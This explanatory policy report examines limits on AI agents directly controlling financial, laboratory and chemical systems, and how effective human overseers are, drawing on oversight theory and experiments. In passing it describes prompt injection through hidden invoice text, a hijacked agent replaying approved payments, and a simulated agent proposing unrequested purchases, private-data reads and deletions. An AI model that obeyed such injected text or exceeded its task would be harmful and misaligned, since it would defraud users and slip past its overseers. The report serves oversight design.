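# Restricting AI agents' control of financial, biological and chemical systems: policy options and the adequacy of human oversight

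## What it means for an AI agent to control a system directly

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of actions using software tools, with little step-by-step instruction. Most of today's agents run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and write responses to the text they receive. Agents can now place trades, make payments, run laboratory instruments, and advise the operators of industrial plants.

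An AI agent controls a system directly when its output changes the system's state without a person acting in between, for example by sending an order, moving money, opening a valve or starting an instrument. Regulators, and the firms and laboratories that use agents, must decide whether to bar them from direct control of sensitive systems, and whether having a person approve or watch an agent's actions provides real protection. These decisions are linked because a human check is the usual alternative to a ban, so a ban looks needlessly restrictive if the check works and much more attractive if it does not.

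### How an agent acts

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats it as a matter of degree. On this account, a system is more agentic if it pursues more complex goals, copes with more complicated surroundings, makes and revises its own plans, and acts directly instead of giving a person information to act on. A ban on direct control would remove only the direct action, so an agent could still do useful work as an adviser.

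A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it turns that text into action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the model may call, such as looking up an account balance or sending an email. It also holds the passwords and enforces the permissions. The model and the harness then work in a cycle. The model writes out a next step and names a tool. The harness runs the tool if the permissions allow it and returns the result as text, which the model uses to plan its next step. The cycle ends when the model reports the task complete or the harness stops it.

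In this design, a model's authority is separate from its ability, so even a very capable model cannot move money without a payment tool or other access to the account. A weak model that has the company's banking password can empty the account.

An agent's tools therefore limit what it can do, and those limits have widened. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and separated those that read or analyse data from those that change something outside the agent. Tools that change things rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not prove that any agent ran the tool. Most of the tools do work of moderate consequence, such as editing files, but those for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception.

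### One payment from request to settlement

An invented example shows where people can intervene in the cycle. A manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On Monday the finance manager tells the agent to pay every approved invoice due that week. One invoice, for $18,400, came by email from a packaging supplier. The same inbox holds a fraudulent email saying that the supplier has changed banks.

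1. Before the agent starts, the manager decides which account it may draw on, how much it may pay at once and which suppliers it may pay. No payment exists yet, so the manager can limit what might go wrong but cannot judge this case.
2. The agent reads the invoice, matches it to a purchase order and picks up the new account number from the email. A colleague following the agent's log could notice the change here.
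3. The agent fills in the payment instruction: payee, account number, amount, date. If the company requires approval, a person now sees the whole instruction, can telephone the supplier and can refuse.
4. The company's payment software and its bank check the credentials, the balance and the limits. A rule may hold the payment for an employee to review, for instance because the account number is new.
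5. The bank sends the payment. Over FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, the receiving bank confirms that it will accept the money and the payment settles, usually within a few seconds. The Federal Reserve's *Asked and answered* (2021), which predates the service's launch, put the maximum at 20 seconds. Nobody can usefully intervene in that time.
6. Afterwards the company can ask for its money back, but it cannot cancel the payment. The Richmond Fed, one of the regional Reserve Banks, lists FedNow among the services whose transactions are final and irrevocable once posted or acknowledged.

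The useful chances to stop a payment all come before the bank sends the money, so an article in the *ABA Banking Journal* (2025), a trade publication for American banks, advised banks to detect fraud as early in the payment flow as they can. The company largely decides how long the early steps take. It can make the agent wait for a signature or let the whole sequence run in under a minute, and it can choose differently for different payments. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a system for tracking who may authorise what, gives an example in which an agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor within its own limits, while a $50,000 payment to a new vendor goes to an employee for approval.

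A company could use "human authorisation" to mean either limits that a manager sets in advance or a signature on the finished instruction. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, distinguishes between the two. In its "Human Present" mode, the user sees and approves the exact purchase. In its "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints beforehand, and the agent later signs for a purchase that fits them. In both modes, the checks must run in deterministic code (ordinary software that gives the same answer every time), never in a language model.

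Constraints approved in advance still leave room for misuse, and *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much in a batch of four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment and at most one switch, then leaves. Later the business decides to switch the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payments fall due before the payment system can verify that decision. An attacker who has taken over the agent can now send the 12 units to the old recipient. If the only limit on alternative recipients is a total of 12 units, the smallest cap that allows every approved plan, the attacker can also send all three 4-unit payments to the wrong recipients. The loss is then all 24 units. A limit of one switch reduces it to 16. No rule can reduce it further without blocking a plan that the payer approved, because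 the system cannot tell a replay of one approved plan from the genuine use of another. Each wrong payment has a valid signature, an approved recipient and the right amount.

### From advice to unsupervised action

The manufacturer could run its agent in one of four ways. If the agent only advises, it recommends a payment and an employee enters it. With a human in the loop, the agent prepares the payment and a person must approve it before it goes through. With a human on the loop, the agent makes the payment while a person watches and may intervene. If the agent is unsupervised, it makes the payment and at most someone reads the record later. The overseer is the person whose job is to approve, watch, correct or stop the agent.

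Scales of this kind go back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It argues that the level is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple task. If that is right, a regulator can set the level for a given use without waiting to see how capable models become. An agent at the "approver" level asks only in specified risky situations and otherwise acts alone, so the phrase "human in the loop" can hide how much the agent does without asking.

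Limiting an agent to advice is safe only if the person weighs the advice before acting on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. A plant operator who moves a valve whenever the agent suggests it can formally refuse, but in practice the agent controls the valve. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it.

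How often each arrangement occurs is uncertain. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a partial count, based on nearly a million tool calls by agents running on the company's Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo. These figures are fairly reassuring, but 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls, Claude itself did the classifying, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

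### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Under this definition, whether control is direct depends on whether a person acts between the agent's output and the change in the system. Agents can avoid or meet that condition in ways that a rule-maker would not intend.

An agent can write a program that runs later. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets agents read and change the settings of laboratory and factory equipment. In one test Claude adjusted a laser, looked at the result through a camera and repeated the process until it had learned how the beam responded. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command, so the model doesn't have to reason at each step. If a technician starts that script the next morning, it is unclear whether the agent controls the laser. A rule about live commands would not cover this case, but a rule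 about every program that an agent helped to write would cover a large and growing share of all software. Stein detected AI assistance in 62% of the new packages of agent tools published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

The script's one advantage over the live agent is that an engineer can read and test it before anyone uses it. It seems reasonable to treat code that a competent person has reviewed as conventional automation, and code that an agent writes and immediately runs as direct control.

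An agent can also act indirectly, by instructing another program that holds a permission it lacks or by paying a person. Toner and colleagues pointed out that software confined to the internet can hire people through online platforms and order physical goods for delivery. Zhu and Cai cite a count of 303 paid tasks on a marketplace where agents can hire people, about a third of which arrived through the software channels that agents use. A hired courier stands between the agent and the result, but may know nothing about the purpose of the errand and has no duty to judge it. A courier would satisfy a rule that merely requires "a person" in between, so an effective rule has to require someone who can see what the action will do and has the authority to refuse it.

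### What separates agents from older automation

Machines have controlled sensitive systems directly for decades. Trading algorithms send orders to exchanges without a trader approving each one. In industrial plants, programmable logic controllers (small, rugged computers) open valves and run pumps according to fixed rules. Safety instrumented systems, which are separate from the ordinary controls, bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. A ban on all direct control by software would stop much of finance and industry, so the case for restricting language-model agents has to be based on how they differ from these older systems.

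AI agents can take a wider range of actions than conventional software. Conventional trade-execution software does a narrow job, whereas an agent can devise a new strategy and carry it out, as Stein notes. An agent with a general tool such as a web browser can also do things that nobody listed in advance.

AI agents' outputs also vary. A controller running fixed rules responds the same way to the same inputs, so engineers can test it against the conditions they expect. According to CISA, developers of language models usually build in some randomness, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. Small failure rates also compound over many tasks. If an agent completes a task correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *k* tasks in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 99% per task, the chance of a hundred successes in a row is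 about 37%.

Language models sometimes fabricate plausible but false information. A conventional controller can act on a false reading from a broken sensor, but it will not generate a reading that no sensor sent.

A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, as text, which creates a weakness with no real counterpart in older systems. An outsider who hides an instruction in a web page, an email or an invoice may get the agent to follow it, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The fraudulent email in the payment example only deceived the agent about a fact, as it might have deceived a clerk, but hidden text in an invoice could redirect the agent to another task. Zhu and Cai observe that once an agent holds credentials, such text can cause it to disclose data or change a system without authority.

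The same flexibility makes agents useful. QuEra, a quantum computing company, had an agent develop a controller for its lasers. Anthropic reports that the controller restores the lasers' exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help.

### A payment, an experiment and a reactor

Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech tested Claude on a routine measurement of the protein in a sample, which requires a liquid-handling robot, a robotic arm and a plate reader to work together. Foam in the samples caused errors, and the researchers had to guide Claude to recognize that the problem was physical and could not be fixed in software. An agent working alone might have kept correcting code while the samples spoiled.

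An agent at a chemical plant might adjust settings to save energy. If a temperature sensor drifted and read too low, the agent could reduce a reactor's cooling. This example is hypothetical because, according to CISA, language models in such plants are mostly in the business networks, away from the equipment.

| | Payment | Laboratory measurement | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from action to harm | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Seconds to hours, depending on the process |
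| Can anyone undo it? | Only if the other side returns the money | The sample is lost, but staff can repeat the work | A wrong setting, if someone notices in time; an injury or a release, no |
| Who bears the loss? | The company, perhaps its bank | The laboratory | The owner, the workers and the neighbours |

The worst cases in finance and laboratories are more far-reaching than the table shows. If many agents withdrew deposits at once, they could drain banks of cash and hurt people who never used an agent, though Stein regards this danger as mostly theoretical so far. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens or toxins could expose its staff or the public to them, and nobody could undo the exposure.

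How much an overseer can do depends on whether the system can wait for a decision, as well as on speed. If nobody approves a payment, the money stays where it is and the supplier has to wait, but a chemical reaction continues while the operator reads the request. Laboratories have both kinds of work. At the University of Washington, an agent monitors a reaction that copies DNA and stops it at the right moment, so a request for approval would be useless if the researcher were away. Requiring approval for every action therefore suits payments much better than reactors, where a late decision can be as harmful as a wrong one.

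Who bears the loss is more relevant to whether a ban is justified. A company that risks its own money has good reason to work out how much oversight is worth paying for. People who live beside a chemical plant delegated nothing to the agent and cannot change its permissions, so the argument for outside regulation, whether a ban or something milder, is stronger when they bear the risk.

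## What a human overseer needs in order to stop a harmful action

A law that requires a chemical company to put a person in charge of its AI agent makes the plant's neighbours safer only if that person can stop a harmful action. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have long studied what this requires. Most of their work concerns older automation, such as process control, autopilots and the scoring systems that governments use, but much of the theory also applies to AI agents.

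### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. An overseer can reliably reduce risk only if some available action would prevent the harm, and the overseer knows what that action is, can carry it out and wants to. The manufacturer's payment to the wrong bank account can illustrate these four conditions.

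- Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. An employee who can reject the $18,400 payment has this power until the bank sends the money. A broken stop button gives only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and choose a response. A screen showing the supplier's name and the amount isn't enough here. The employee also needs to see that the account number is new and came from an email.
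- Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions mean that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the other interests at stake. An employee whose bonus depends on clearing invoices quickly has a reason not to look closely.

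An overseer needs to meet all four conditions, so a company can't make up for poor information by giving the overseer more power to stop the system. How much of each is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify it. Their conditions can therefore help explain why an overseer is failing, but they can't be used to determine whether a particular overseer is good enough. Sterz and colleagues also find that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, barely addresses intentions.

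The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts the same four conditions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes two public programmes in which the employer undermined them in ways that better software would not have fixed. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued. On the EDPS's reading, the Australian staff had the power and knowledge to stop wrong notices, but management gave them reasons not to.

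### Control without anyone at the switch

In the debate over autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. In response, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control and applies them to the whole system of people and machines.

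The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must also be one that would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Similarly, if every invoice in a test is genuine, a payment agent that pays whatever arrives in the inbox will produce the same results as one that verifies suppliers.

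The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who was in a position to answer for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility for the crash traces back to the decision to drink.

On this account, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. The reasons that a system tracks may also be those of its designers or of legislators, so a well-designed and well-tested automatic shutdown can be under meaningful human control even if nobody is watching when it trips. Regulators who want human control therefore don't have to require human approval of each action.

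The idea is hard to apply. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) notes that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition. An inspector can check whether a stop button works, but would struggle to check how an agent would respond to every morally relevant change in its circumstances. The four conditions are more practical for judging an individual overseer.

### The time condition

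Time pressure can defeat an overseer who is otherwise well placed. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it, and that someone with a split second may not even reach the button. An overseer who watches an agent as it acts can prevent a harm only if:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to irreversible harm*

Suppose a trading agent starts sending one bad order a second. The overseer takes a minute to notice, three and a half minutes to work out what is wrong and half a minute to stop the agent. In those five minutes the agent sends 300 orders. A kill switch, which stops an agent and cancels its pending actions, would prevent at most 30 of them by making the last step instant. Limiting the agent to one order a minute would reduce the total to 5.

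If an agent needs an overseer's approval before it acts, the action can't cause harm until the overseer approves it. The overseer can therefore take as long as necessary, provided that waiting is harmless, as it is for most payments but not for a chemical reaction that is already running.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, recommended automatic shutdown for industrial plants wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised instead. An operator can do this manually if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. With somewhat less time, heavily practised responses may help. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded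 that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

This rule is demanding, but it seems right for agents too. A person watching an agent cannot prevent harm that happens within seconds. In that case, the options are automatic protection, a slower agent or no agent.

### Too many actions to review

Making the agent wait solves the timing problem but creates a backlog of requests for the overseer. In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 600 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful, and an overseer who spends two minutes on each action catches 90% of the harmful ones. The overseer would need 20 hours to review each day's actions and would still miss one harmful action every five days on average.

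An overseer who reviews 600 actions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. If two of those actions are harmful and the overseer detects 40% of harmful actions at that speed, an average of 1.2 harmful actions a day get through, six times as many as at a 90% detection rate.

Suppose that software ranks each day's actions by risk and the overseer reviews only the top 60, which include 90% of the harmful ones. At two minutes each, this takes two hours. The overseer reviews an average of 1.8 harmful actions a day and misses 10% of them, or 0.18. Another 0.2 never reach the overseer, so an average of 0.38 harmful actions a day get through.

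| What the overseer reviews | Time needed | Harmful actions missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 600, two minutes each | 20 hours | 0.2 |
| All 600, 48 seconds each | 8 hours | 1.2 |
| 240 chosen at random, two minutes each | 8 hours | 1.28 |
| The riskiest 60, two minutes each | 2 hours | 0.38 |

The row for random selection shows that the improvement comes from the ranking. Reviewing fewer, randomly selected actions more carefully does slightly worse than rushing through all of them. On these assumptions, the ranking doesn't have to be very good. Reviewing 60 actions carefully works better than rushing through 600 if the 60 include more than about 44% of the harmful ones.

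Sterz and colleagues describe a method that ranks by uncertainty. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks one. This combination made more accurate decisions on some tasks. But a system may be confidently wrong, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often can't judge the limits of their own abilities. Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem. The misdirected payments in Zheng and colleagues' example all had valid signatures, approved recipients and correct amounts, so a ranking based on those features would have put them near the bottom of the list.

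A company also has to decide what to do about the harmful actions that still get through, almost two every working week in the best affordable case above. It might tolerate that many mistaken refunds, but not that many toxic releases. Checking a sample of completed actions can reveal a pattern of errors, but as the EDPS notes, the damage may already be done by then.

### How automation weakens the overseer

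Bainbridge's main argument was that automation itself erodes the overseer's ability, which the volume example treats as fixed. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. These include taking over when the machine fails, which is often the hardest task.

An operator who has only been monitoring an automated process is badly prepared to take control of it. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. And an operator who hasn't been running the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge reported that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was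 doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when very little happens there. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring, which leaves the problem of who notices when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

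Bainbridge also argued that the monitor has "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. This argument fits an agent that tunes a reactor by weighing hundreds of readings at once, but it fits the payment agent much less well, because an employee can telephone the supplier about a new account number without being better than the agent at processing invoices. Human review is most promising where checking an action is much easier than choosing it.

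*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) updates Bainbridge's argument, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. After many routine requests, the overseer develops approval fatigue, a decline in attention to each new request. The overseer also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it.

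Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's machines didn't have. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, and the next overseer will find mistakes harder to spot.

The evidence for these steps varies. Decades of research on automation support the claims about attention and unused skills. Evidence for the same effects in people who supervise AI agents is newer and includes programmers' own accounts of their work. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, and their best support for it is the finding that users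 prefer chatbots that agree with them too readily.

### Three objections and the replies

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow a plan of many steps while it runs. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. People will probably adapt somewhat, for example by learning which requests deserve attention. But they will learn the typical mistakes of one generation of agents, and the next may make different ones.

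Better explanations and logs won't solve the problem on their own, although Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who say they will. An explanation can be wrong, and a plausible one can make people trust a bad recommendation more. The EDPS says that explanations mostly clarify how a system handles routine cases, while people are needed most in unusual ones. Better tools also can't fix a schedule that leaves 48 seconds for each decision.

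The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the ratings of inattentive people could make matters worse. Even if alignment succeeded, an independent check on payments would still be useful, because a well-intentioned agent could believe a fraudulent email.

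### Whether the remedies fit the limits

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, which can be tested against the limits on time and volume. One is deliberate friction, which makes the overseer think before approving an action. For instance, the overseer might have to record an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change that opinion. If this adds one minute to each review, checking all 600 actions takes 30 hours instead of 20, while checking the riskiest 60 takes three hours instead of two. Friction is therefore practical only when something else has already reduced the number of actions to review. Any added step also makes it harder for an overseer to stop an agent in time.

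Rotation replaces a tired overseer with a rested one, but the 20 hours of work remain and take three people to cover. In a continuous process, if attention lasts about half an hour and a new overseer needs 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, handovers could cancel much of the benefit unless shifts overlap.

Skill practice means regularly doing the work without the agent. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Practice protects the knowledge that oversight depends on and can help an overseer understand a problem faster. It cannot make a person fast enough to stop failures that take a second or two. An hour of practice a day would also cut the time for reviewing each action from 48 seconds to 42.

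Some less prominent proposals better suit the limits of human overseers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest written bounds on what an agent may do without approval, review of related actions in batches, and automated checks of anything that doesn't require judgement, such as whether an account number matches the supplier's record. These measures reduce the number of decisions that reach a person. Automated checks can also block an action in a fraction of a second, faster than any overseer can. It makes sense to adopt these measures first, then use friction, rotation and practice to protect the quality of the remaining reviews.

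But more automation creates its own problems. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of a solution that makes a problem worse to the standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation. An automated check can fail without alerting anyone, and an overseer who relies on it may stop looking for the errors it was meant to catch.

A company can test whether an overseer is still paying attention by planting known errors among the requests. Adding six a day to the riskiest 60 would take another 12 minutes to review and raise the share of bad actions from 3% to about 12%. Over 20 working days, the company would have 120 tests, enough to roughly estimate the detection rate that the volume example assumed. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.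 Telling overseers which errors were planted might avoid this. According to the EDPS, airport-style X-ray screening software inserts fictional threats into the images and immediately shows the screener whether they caught them, so the screener knows that the error was a test. For an agent, the company would also have to make sure that a planted action could never take effect if the overseer approved it.

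### Flawed systems and misplaced blame

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, disputed the idea that even an ineffective overseer is better than none. As Sterz and colleagues report, Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they commonly called for human discretion in automated decisions, although research suggested that people often supervise such systems badly. Green worried that requiring human discretion gives flawed systems a legitimacy they haven't earned, because officials can point to the person in charge. He wanted institutions to show evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

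Sterz and colleagues answer that the evidence is mixed. People have caught automated errors in some studies, and researchers are learning what helps them do it. They think it is premature to dismiss oversight before defining what makes it effective. This doesn't really conflict with Green's demand for evidence, since the four conditions indicate what an institution would have to demonstrate. The main disagreement is over what to do while the evidence is missing. Green's position implies that an untested overseer shouldn't count in favour of deployment. That seems the better rule for irreversible actions, where a single failure may cause lasting harm. For small, reversible payments, a company could reasonably start with an untested overseer and measure the results.

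The EDPS largely agrees with Green. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises EU institutions not to deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. A company could apply the same idea by asking whether it would still run the agent if the overseer caught only 40% of the harmful actions. If not, the company should measure the overseer's detection rate, because the safety case depends on that rate.

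A different danger is that the overseer takes the blame when the technology fails. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people and automated systems share responsibility, argues in a passage quoted by the EDPS that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The overseer with 48 seconds per action could easily end up in this position. When a harmful action gets through, the log will record that this person approved it, but it may not record who decided that one person could review 600 actions a day.

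Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had causal power, adequate knowledge and self-control. An overseer who lacked one of these was ineffective, and for the same reason was not to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would trace the responsibility further back. They discuss a pilot who gets locked into a collision-avoidance system that prevents the right manoeuvre. The pilot had a duty to check beforehand that the system would allow the manoeuvre, but also had to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If they failed, they are responsible.

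A court may disagree, since some forms of legal liability don't require knowledge or intention. Overseers should also remain accountable to some degree. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must justify their decisions to pay closer attention, although having to file a report after every override could discourage overrides. To address this, the EDPS checklist gives operators the authority to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal, sets a maximum workload for each shift and requires a root-cause analysis after failures. Overseers would still have to explain their approvals under these rules, but their employer would also have to account for the workload.

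## Experiments on people who check automated decisions

Controlled experiments can show what share of an automated system's errors people catch. Researchers have run such experiments with simulated cockpits since the 1990s and with AI agents in the past two years.

### Missed problems and bad advice

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared two groups of students who did a simulated flight task, one with a computer aid and one without. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. It was usually right, but it sometimes failed to report a problem or recommended the wrong response. Both groups could see instruments that were always accurate.

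The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those who had it made errors of omission, missing problems because the aid had not pointed them out, and errors of commission, following recommendations that contradicted both their training and the instruments.

The distinction between errors of omission and commission matters for the choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. An employee who watches a payment agent and steps in when fraud software raises an alert is prone to errors of omission whenever the software raises no alert. Requiring the employee to approve each payment ensures that somebody sees it. But a request for approval is also a recommendation to approve, so it invites errors of commission.

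Findings from students using a 1990s computer aid may not apply to pilots or to people checking a language model. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the wider research and found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. Training and instructions did not prevent it. They also found that practice alone does not overcome complacency, which is poor monitoring of automation when other tasks compete for attention.

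A second signature on a payment may therefore add less protection than it seems to if both employees trust the same recommendation. The review doesn't show that expertise is worthless, because an expert who is biased towards the machine can still catch more errors than a novice.

### Larger samples and the average result

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality. In the Commission's own account of the work, the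 EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Discrimination is especially hard for an overseer to catch because it appears in a pattern of choices, and each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates were deliberately given equal credentials, so a recommendation of any one of them could look reasonable. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased its suggestions were, and people's choices mirrored the bias. An overseer who approves trades one at a time would have the same trouble catching an agent that adds slightly too much risk to each. Software that adds up the total exposure would detect the problem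 sooner.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether knowing about AI protects people from automation bias. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A short course for overseers could therefore make them more trusting of AI without making them better judges of its advice. But the researchers did not assign participants their level of knowledge, so some other difference between the groups may explain the pattern.

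*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best source on the average effect of combining people with AI. This meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The combinations did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.23. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

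The second pattern supports Bainbridge's argument that people can't sensibly monitor a machine that makes better decisions than they do. It doesn't settle whether to keep an overseer, because the experiments measured average performance, and a company might accept slightly worse average decisions from its payment system to stop one ruinous transfer. Most of the experiments also predate AI agents, and participants usually judged a single recommendation rather than monitoring a long series of actions.

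### Approving an agent's actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people's approval of an agent's actions more directly. The 113 participants, all US residents without a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

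Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5, in August 2026) let eight actions through and referred ten to the 44 participants. In the third, 35 people set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

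People who reviewed every action approved 40% of the seven unrequested ones. When the language model filtered actions first, people approved 46%. The filter correctly referred all seven to a person every time, so those that went ahead did so because someone approved them.

The people who wrote their own rules did worst, letting through 60% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which deferred most decisions until the agent was running, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

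The arrangements took about the same amount of time. People who approved everything spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. Those with the filter spent 120 seconds, and those with rules spent 129, including the time they spent writing the rules.

Some of this comparison is weak. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and that group's disadvantage against the filter was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Unrequested actions are also not always harmful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, people who approved everything let through 32% instead of 40%. That is still a lot, given that the screen described the actions in plain language and included the amount or the recipient.

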